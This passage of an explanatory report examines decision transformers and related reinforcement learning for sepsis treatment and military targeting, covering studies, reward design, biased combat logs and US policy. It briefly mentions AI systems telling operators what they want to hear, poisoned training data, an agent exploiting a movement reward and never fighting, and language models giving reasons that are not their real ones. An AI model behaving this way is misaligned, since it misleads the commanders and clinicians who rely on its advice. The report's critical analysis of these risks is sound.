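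Fatemi and colleagues tested the method on 2,942 patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 282 died. It flagged 2.7% of the patients who died as being in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, and wrongly flagged 0.2% of survivors. If these percentages apply to the whole test group, they amount to about eight patients who died and five who survived. A flag lasting more than eight hours was more informative, since it occurred in 32.6% of patients who died and 0.5% of survivors.

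Even a correct prediction of death does not prove that the death was unavoidable. In this study, a fatal record can end when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment, so the network may learn to recognise patients whose doctors had given up hope. If doctors then gave up sooner because of the flag, its predictions would appear to come true. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the method alone or using it to deny anyone treatment, and they had not tested it on another hospital's records.

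In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) made the warnings more cautious. They used a network to estimate the distribution of outcomes for each treatment, then rated the treatment by the average of its worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. They also added the penalty from conservative Q-learning.

On MIMIC-IV, the new method gave warnings about 10 hours earlier on average and raised the area under the curve from 0.66 to 0.79. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a more alarming score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Either of the method's two changes alone raised it to about 0.77. The first warnings also came earlier for patients who survived, so earlier false alarms account for some of the extra notice.

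In theory, focusing on the worst outcomes should add little here, because the only outcomes are death (−1) and survival (0). If the risk of death is p, the average of the worst 10% of outcomes is −p/0.1, or −1 once p reaches 10%, so a 5% risk becomes −0.5. This has the same effect as a stricter threshold, so the better ranking of patients probably comes from how the networks were trained.

### How doctors use the advice

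Warnings seem safer than recommendations because they leave the choice to the doctor. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 228 US critical care physicians (*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, 2026). The physicians chose treatments for up to six difficult written cases, for which five experts had already rated every possible choice. The advice came from a model that predicts mortality using data on similar past patients, not from a return-conditioned model.

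| Advice | Physicians' choices rated optimal | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did significantly better with a single recommendation than with options to avoid, though no kind of advice differed significantly from no advice. They often improved a poor recommendation by choosing a neighbouring dose, but poor warnings were harder to correct. When warnings wrongly covered good treatments, physicians chose those treatments 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice. A false warning can therefore keep a patient from getting the right treatment even though the doctor makes the decision.

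Sivaraman and colleagues had first evaluated the same model on 6,928 recorded patients by weighted importance sampling, and its policy scored significantly higher than the doctors' decisions. In cases where the reasonable treatments differed widely, the policy's estimated value was slightly lower than the doctors', although that difference could be due to chance. Doctors most want help with these cases, and an average over all patients doesn't show how the policy performs on them.

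### Evidence from patients

No published trial seems to have used a return-conditioned model to recommend or choose doses for real patients. The studies by Abdul Rahman and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues used only existing records. Most value-based methods for other intensive-care decisions have also been tested only on records. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) trained and tested its policies on 47,144 recorded stays. *DeepEN* (2025), which deals with tube feeding, calls for tests in silent mode, where the software only records its advice.

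Other reinforcement learning methods have been tested on small numbers of hospital patients. *Optimized Glycemic Control of Type 2 Diabetes with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang et al., 2023) tested a model that recommended insulin doses for 16 patients. Their average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar. However, the trial had no control group, and with only 16 patients, the true rate of severe episodes could still be as high as 17%. Insulin dosing is also an easier case than sepsis treatment, because staff can measure insulin's effect within hours and usually reverse an overdose with sugar.

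### Medical-device rules

A successful trial would not be enough for a hospital to start using such a model. In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, puts software that informs treatment decisions in class III, the most strictly regulated class, if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. A model that recommends vasopressor doses would very probably be in class III. Before selling it, the manufacturer would need to have it assessed by an independent body and would normally have to provide results from a clinical investigation on patients. These requirements may change, because the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation in December 2025.

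In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. A decision transformer would have difficulty meeting this condition, because a map showing which measurements influenced a recommended dose does not explain why the dose is right. A model that controlled an infusion pump directly would not qualify. If a trial posed a significant risk to patients, the Food and Drug Administration would have to approve it before it began.

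Retraining also causes difficulty because it produces a new policy. Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to get specified future changes approved in advance if they describe the changes and show how they will test them. Even without retraining, a manufacturer would probably need evidence for every target return that a doctor could select.

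## What is known about its use in lethal military decisions?

Military research on decision transformers is less advanced than the work on intensive care. No public source seems to describe an armed force using a return-conditioned model for decisions about killing, or testing one for that purpose outside simulation, though secret programmes may exist. Researchers have published a few simulation studies of decision transformers, and many more of agents that learn by trial and error in combat simulators.

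### Decision transformers in military research

The closest known work is on torpedo defence. *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Training of Torpedo Countermeasure Policies via Decision Transformer* (Yoon, 2026) presents a model that learns from existing expert data how to counter an incoming torpedo. Yoon, an engineer at the South Korean arms maker LIG Nex1, reports that training took minutes instead of hours and that the model performed about as well as agents trained with PPO, a standard method of trial-and-error learning. The expert data almost certainly came from simulations or exercises, because real torpedo attacks are so rare.

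*Multi-AUV Pursuit-Evasion Game* applies decision transformers to underwater robots that chase or evade one another. The training data came from another learning program that was trained in a simulator, so the data covers only what that program did there.

Two other projects are further from lethal decisions. *Real-time Network Intrusion Detection via Decision Transformers* (2023) uses decision transformers to detect attacks on computer networks. In *Development and Evaluation of Transformer-Based Basic Fighter Maneuver Decision-Support Scheme*, Dong, He and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on a database of air combat engagements to suggest manoeuvres to the pilot. Like a decision transformer, it learns from records.

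### Agents that learn in combat simulators

Most military research differs from this. One example uses ReLeGSim, a turn-based German combat simulator in which each side commands up to ten companies and one side tries to take an area that the other must hold. In a joint project of Airbus and the German armed forces, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues trained an agent to command one side (*Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, 2023). Transformers process the map and the lists of forces. The agent writes its orders with a vocabulary of 22 words, digits and punctuation marks, and a filter blocks impossible orders, such as one to a unit that no longer exists.

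The operator can give the agent an objective in words, such as attacking as quickly as possible or minimizing its own troop losses, and can change it during the battle. The objective resembles a target return because it changes how the same network behaves. But the agent learned from rewards for pursuing each objective over a billion simulated steps, which took seven days, rather than from a log of past battles. It could therefore try an attack that no officer would order and learn from the simulated result, which a decision transformer cannot do. Möbius and colleagues describe the approach as still in the research stage.

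Lebanoff, Paul and colleagues used a model closer to a decision transformer in *A Comparison of Behavior Cloning Methods in Developing Interactive Opposing-Force Agents*. They wanted realistic opponents for training games. They first logged 1,000 episodes in which a simple hand-written program controlled a soldier in a walled area with 100 other stationary soldiers, 50 enemy and 50 friendly. A GPT-2-type transformer learned to imitate the program from recent observations, without a target return, and then improved by trial and error.

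Over 50 runs, the transformer averaged 59.6 points and the hand-written program 36.5. But the transformer's median score was 26.7, slightly below the program's 28.6, so its higher average came from a minority of high-scoring runs.

Air combat research also relies on simulators. In *Decision-making and confrontation in close-range air combat* (2025), an agent that learned by playing against itself won more than 75% of its simulated fights against people. Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, trained a policy on a simulated F-16 and used it to fly four other types of aircraft. With a flight controller adapted to each type, it won 45.5% of its fights on average. These win rates depend on the simulated opponents and weapons, so they are not estimates of performance in war.

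### The targeting systems in the news

The 2026 debate over targeting concerns a different kind of AI system from decision transformers. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describe tools that combine intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets. They mention reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System includes Anthropic's language model Claude. Language models can also match weapons to targets, as in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025).

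None of these systems learns by predicting actions from a log labelled with returns, so their successes and failures are weak evidence about decision transformers. Some of the dangers that Rosen and Anderson-Samways list, such as telling operators what they want to hear, are drawn from research on language models. Others apply to both kinds of system, including poisoned training data, badly chosen rewards and enemies who use unfamiliar tactics.

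### A number for every death

A system that learns from rewards needs a number for every outcome that matters, including deaths. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) lists these numbers for a tool under development at the US Army Cyber Institute, which is meant to suggest plans of attack to the leader of a squad of about ten soldiers. The tool's agent, which learns in a simulator, earns 0.45 for each enemy killed and loses 0.50 for each friendly soldier killed. It earns another 5 for destroying the whole enemy squad and loses 5 if its own squad is destroyed, but the list has no entry for civilians.

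Suppose nine of the ten friendly soldiers die in an attack that kills all ten enemies. Ignoring the small rewards for movement, the attack earns 5 + 4.5 − 4.5 = 5. A second attack kills nine enemies without any friendly losses and earns 4.05. Few commanders would prefer the first attack, but a decision transformer trained on these scores would treat it as the better example. A user who asked for a return of 5 also couldn't tell from the number alone that nine friendly soldiers could die.

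Small rewards can cause trouble too. Corbett tested five training setups, with these results:

| Setup | Average reward | Enemy kills per episode | Friendly losses per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning rate | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No rewards for individual kills and losses | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

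In the three setups with the highest rewards, the agent killed nobody, although its mission was to destroy the enemy squad. Corbett thinks the agent settled too early on a mediocre plan. The reward may also have contributed, because the agent earned 0.002 for every decision that brought it closer to the enemy. Over the maximum of 5,000 decisions, that could add up to 10, slightly more than the 9.5 for destroying the enemy squad without a loss. A decision transformer trained on these episodes and conditioned on a high return would approach the enemy without fighting.

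Lebanoff and colleagues gave their simulated soldier 1 point for shooting an enemy and took away 4 for shooting an ally, so hitting five enemies and one ally still earned a point. The soldier lost 10 points for walking into a wall, more than for shooting two allies. These values are harmless in a training game, where they serve to make the agent move sensibly, but in a log of real combat they would determine which deaths the model accepts.

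Möbius and colleagues warn that units rewarded only for eliminating enemies may neglect their own casualties and the mission. Adding penalties for other harms helps only if the designer has thought of those harms and can measure them.

### What a combat log leaves out

In its report on AI decision support for commanders, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) writes that combat records are scarce and often misleading. Wars are infrequent and differ in terrain, weapons and enemy. Commanders struggle to get accurate data even on their own forces, and data about the enemy depends on where the sensors were and whether the enemy was trying to deceive them.

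The outcome of a strike can be especially hard to record. Suppose a log covers 100 air strikes on similar targets, 50 in vehicles on open ground and 50 in buildings. The strikes on vehicles killed civilians in five cases, and observers recorded all five. The strikes on buildings killed civilians in 15 cases, but investigators reached the rubble and recorded the deaths in only two of them.

| Target in | Strikes | Killed civilians | Recorded as killing civilians | Recorded as clean |
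|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 50 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Building | 50 | 15 | 2 | 48 |

A model conditioned on a strike with no recorded civilian deaths will choose to attack in a building 52% of the time. That is slightly more often than the commanders did, even though strikes in buildings killed civilians three times as often as other strikes. With accurate records, the model would do so 44% of the time. The penalty for harm therefore falls most heavily on the strikes that someone investigated. If an investigation finds more bodies months later, someone has to correct the log and retrain the model.

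Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a related problem, in which a system learns to prefer low-value targets because hits on them are easier to confirm. A log of strikes also doesn't show what would have happened if commanders had approved the strikes they refused. Those refusals may be the best evidence of good judgement, but they have no outcome from which to calculate a return.

The shortage of records affects testing as well as training. A hospital can run a model without showing doctors its output, then compare its advice with their decisions for thousands of patients a year. An army at peace has no battles to compare with the model's advice, and its exercises differ from battle because its own troops play the enemy under safety rules.

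### An enemy who responds

Military decisions differ from medical ones in that an enemy will look for patterns in what an army does. Suppose a log covers 100 supply convoys. Eighty took the northern road and 20 took the southern road, and four were ambushed on each. Of the 92 convoys that arrived safely, 76 went north, so a model conditioned on safe arrival goes north 83% of the time. A program that always takes the model's most probable action goes north every time.

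If the enemy can ambush only one road at a time and notices the pattern, it will wait in the north. It will then catch 83% of the convoys, or all of them if the program always takes the most probable action. Choosing between the roads with equal probability would limit the enemy to half the convoys. This risk doesn't appear in the log, which records only how the enemy behaved before it faced the model.

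Tang and colleagues prove a narrow guarantee for games in which the opponent is the only source of chance. A return-conditioned policy reaches its target if the new opponent acts exactly like the opponents in the logged episodes that reached it. Those opponents often played badly. Their remedy, which labels each action with its worst logged result, would not solve the convoy problem, because ambushes happened on both roads and so both have the same worst result.

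Another approach is to model the enemy. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous UAV Maneuvering Decisions by Refining Opponent Strategies*, use offline reinforcement learning to refine a model of the opposing drone's decisions, and take its strategy into account when choosing manoeuvres. This is better than treating the opponent as part of the environment, but the opponent can still change tactics. According to CSET, no system can fully remove uncertainty about what the enemy will do.

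### The case for using such models

Speed is the most common argument for learned military policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike* (2023) reports a policy that assigns weapons to targets in a few milliseconds. If the enemy shoots down a weapon aimed at an important target, the policy can redirect another in flight. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) uses an agent to decide which incoming drones to intercept first, in a simulation with uncertain observations. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* says that planners hope for better, faster or different options for people to consider.

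When someone has to check a model's advice, the time needed for checking limits how much a faster model can speed up the decision. Suppose a program proposes 60 targets an hour and a careful review takes ten minutes. Keeping up would take ten officers, and a single officer would have one minute per target. Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2022) propose combining human and machine speed by letting an operator watch and change any of the agent's commands. This works only if the commands come slowly enough for the operator to judge them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that time pressure makes recommendations hard to verify, so operators tend to trust them.

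Supporters can also point to consistency. A fixed network that always takes its most probable action will do the same thing in the same situation, however tired or angry the soldiers around it are. But if 100 units use the same network, they will also all make the same mistake, and an enemy can exploit consistent behaviour, as the convoy example shows.

The argument most specific to decision transformers is that they learn without live trials. Yoon presents this as a way to avoid risky trial and error and to give human operators decision support sooner. The benefit would be greatest where good records exist but no good simulator does, which seems to be rare in military work.

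CSET distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from those about human interactions, for which accurate models don't exist. Engineers can simulate a torpedo's path fairly well, so an agent can learn by trial and error in the simulator. Yoon found that such agents performed about as well as the decision transformer. The decision transformer's advantage in that case is shorter training. For decisions that depend on how people will behave, both the simulators and the combat logs are poor.

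In Corbett's work, trial and error ran for nearly four hours in the standard setup and failed, so Corbett suggests starting from the squad leader's own plan as an expert example. One of the proposed methods would imitate the plan, and another would also use the reward to improve on it. Neither has been tried yet in this tool. A decision transformer could learn little from a single plan, because the plan has no recorded outcome and there is nothing to compare it with.

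The case for using a learned policy is strongest in narrow defensive tasks, such as stopping an incoming missile or torpedo, where the physics is predictable, there is little time to decide and the target is not a person. The case is much weaker for choosing people to attack. Even in defensive tasks, a mistake can kill the crew or bring down a friendly aircraft, and developers have to show that a decision transformer is better than existing rules and optimisation programs.

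### What RAND and CSET recommend

RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, assessed reinforcement learning for decisions by senior commanders. Its report, *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024), found that the US Department of Defense probably has too few people with the necessary skills and has difficulty keeping them. Larger tasks need more data, and the department may be able to supply enough only for narrow applications.

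Trust is another limit. Bunch and colleagues expect people to accept such systems mainly for processes that people already carry out, whose results they can therefore judge. A superhuman planner would be most valuable for larger processes, but commanders would have the least reason to trust it there because nobody can reasonably evaluate those processes. Bunch and colleagues found solutions to many individual problems in the literature, but none that solved all the problems a broad military application would probably have.

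They recommend starting with small, narrow problems and first establishing what reinforcement learning adds to existing technology. Their assessment does not single out decision transformers. Learning from a log removes the need for a simulator during training but makes good data more important.

CSET focuses more on how commanders use decision support. It recommends that they specify when, where and in what circumstances a unit may use a system, and that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination. It also recommends certifying units repeatedly and giving each an officer responsible for AI who records errors and harm. These records would help a decision transformer, since a log of successful operations contains few failures to learn from, but they would still omit deaths that nobody discovers.

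### Directive 3000.09 and decision support

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and the directive does not require a person to approve every shot.

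The directive also requires developers to verify the hardware and software and to test the weapon under realistic conditions. The tests should show that the weapon works as intended against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. If developers change the weapon after its operational tests, they must check that its safety features still work. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The exceptions include some supervised defences against sudden attacks.

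The requirement about adaptive adversaries would be particularly hard for a weapon controlled by a decision transformer to meet, because the model's training data describes only past adversaries. Retraining the model would require new tests, and changing its target return arguably would too. The directive sets no maximum failure rate, so the reviewers would have to decide how much evidence is enough.

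A decision transformer that only recommended targets might avoid these requirements. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action. Policymakers have paid less attention to such software because a person still makes the final decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider this a mistake because the system has already determined which options that person sees.

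The commander remains responsible under the laws of war, regardless of who or what drew up the target list. But holding the commander responsible after a strike does not ensure that anyone could have spotted the error beforehand. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore want the directive to require a named, accountable person for each engagement that involves such a system, and careful human review of every proposed target. They also call for legal reviews and human-readable records of the system's reasoning.

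Decision transformers do not fit the last of these proposals because they output only an action and perhaps a probability. The probability describes what people in the logged data did before a certain return. It does not show why a target is lawful or who else is in the building. A language model can at least write out reasons, although they may not be the real ones.
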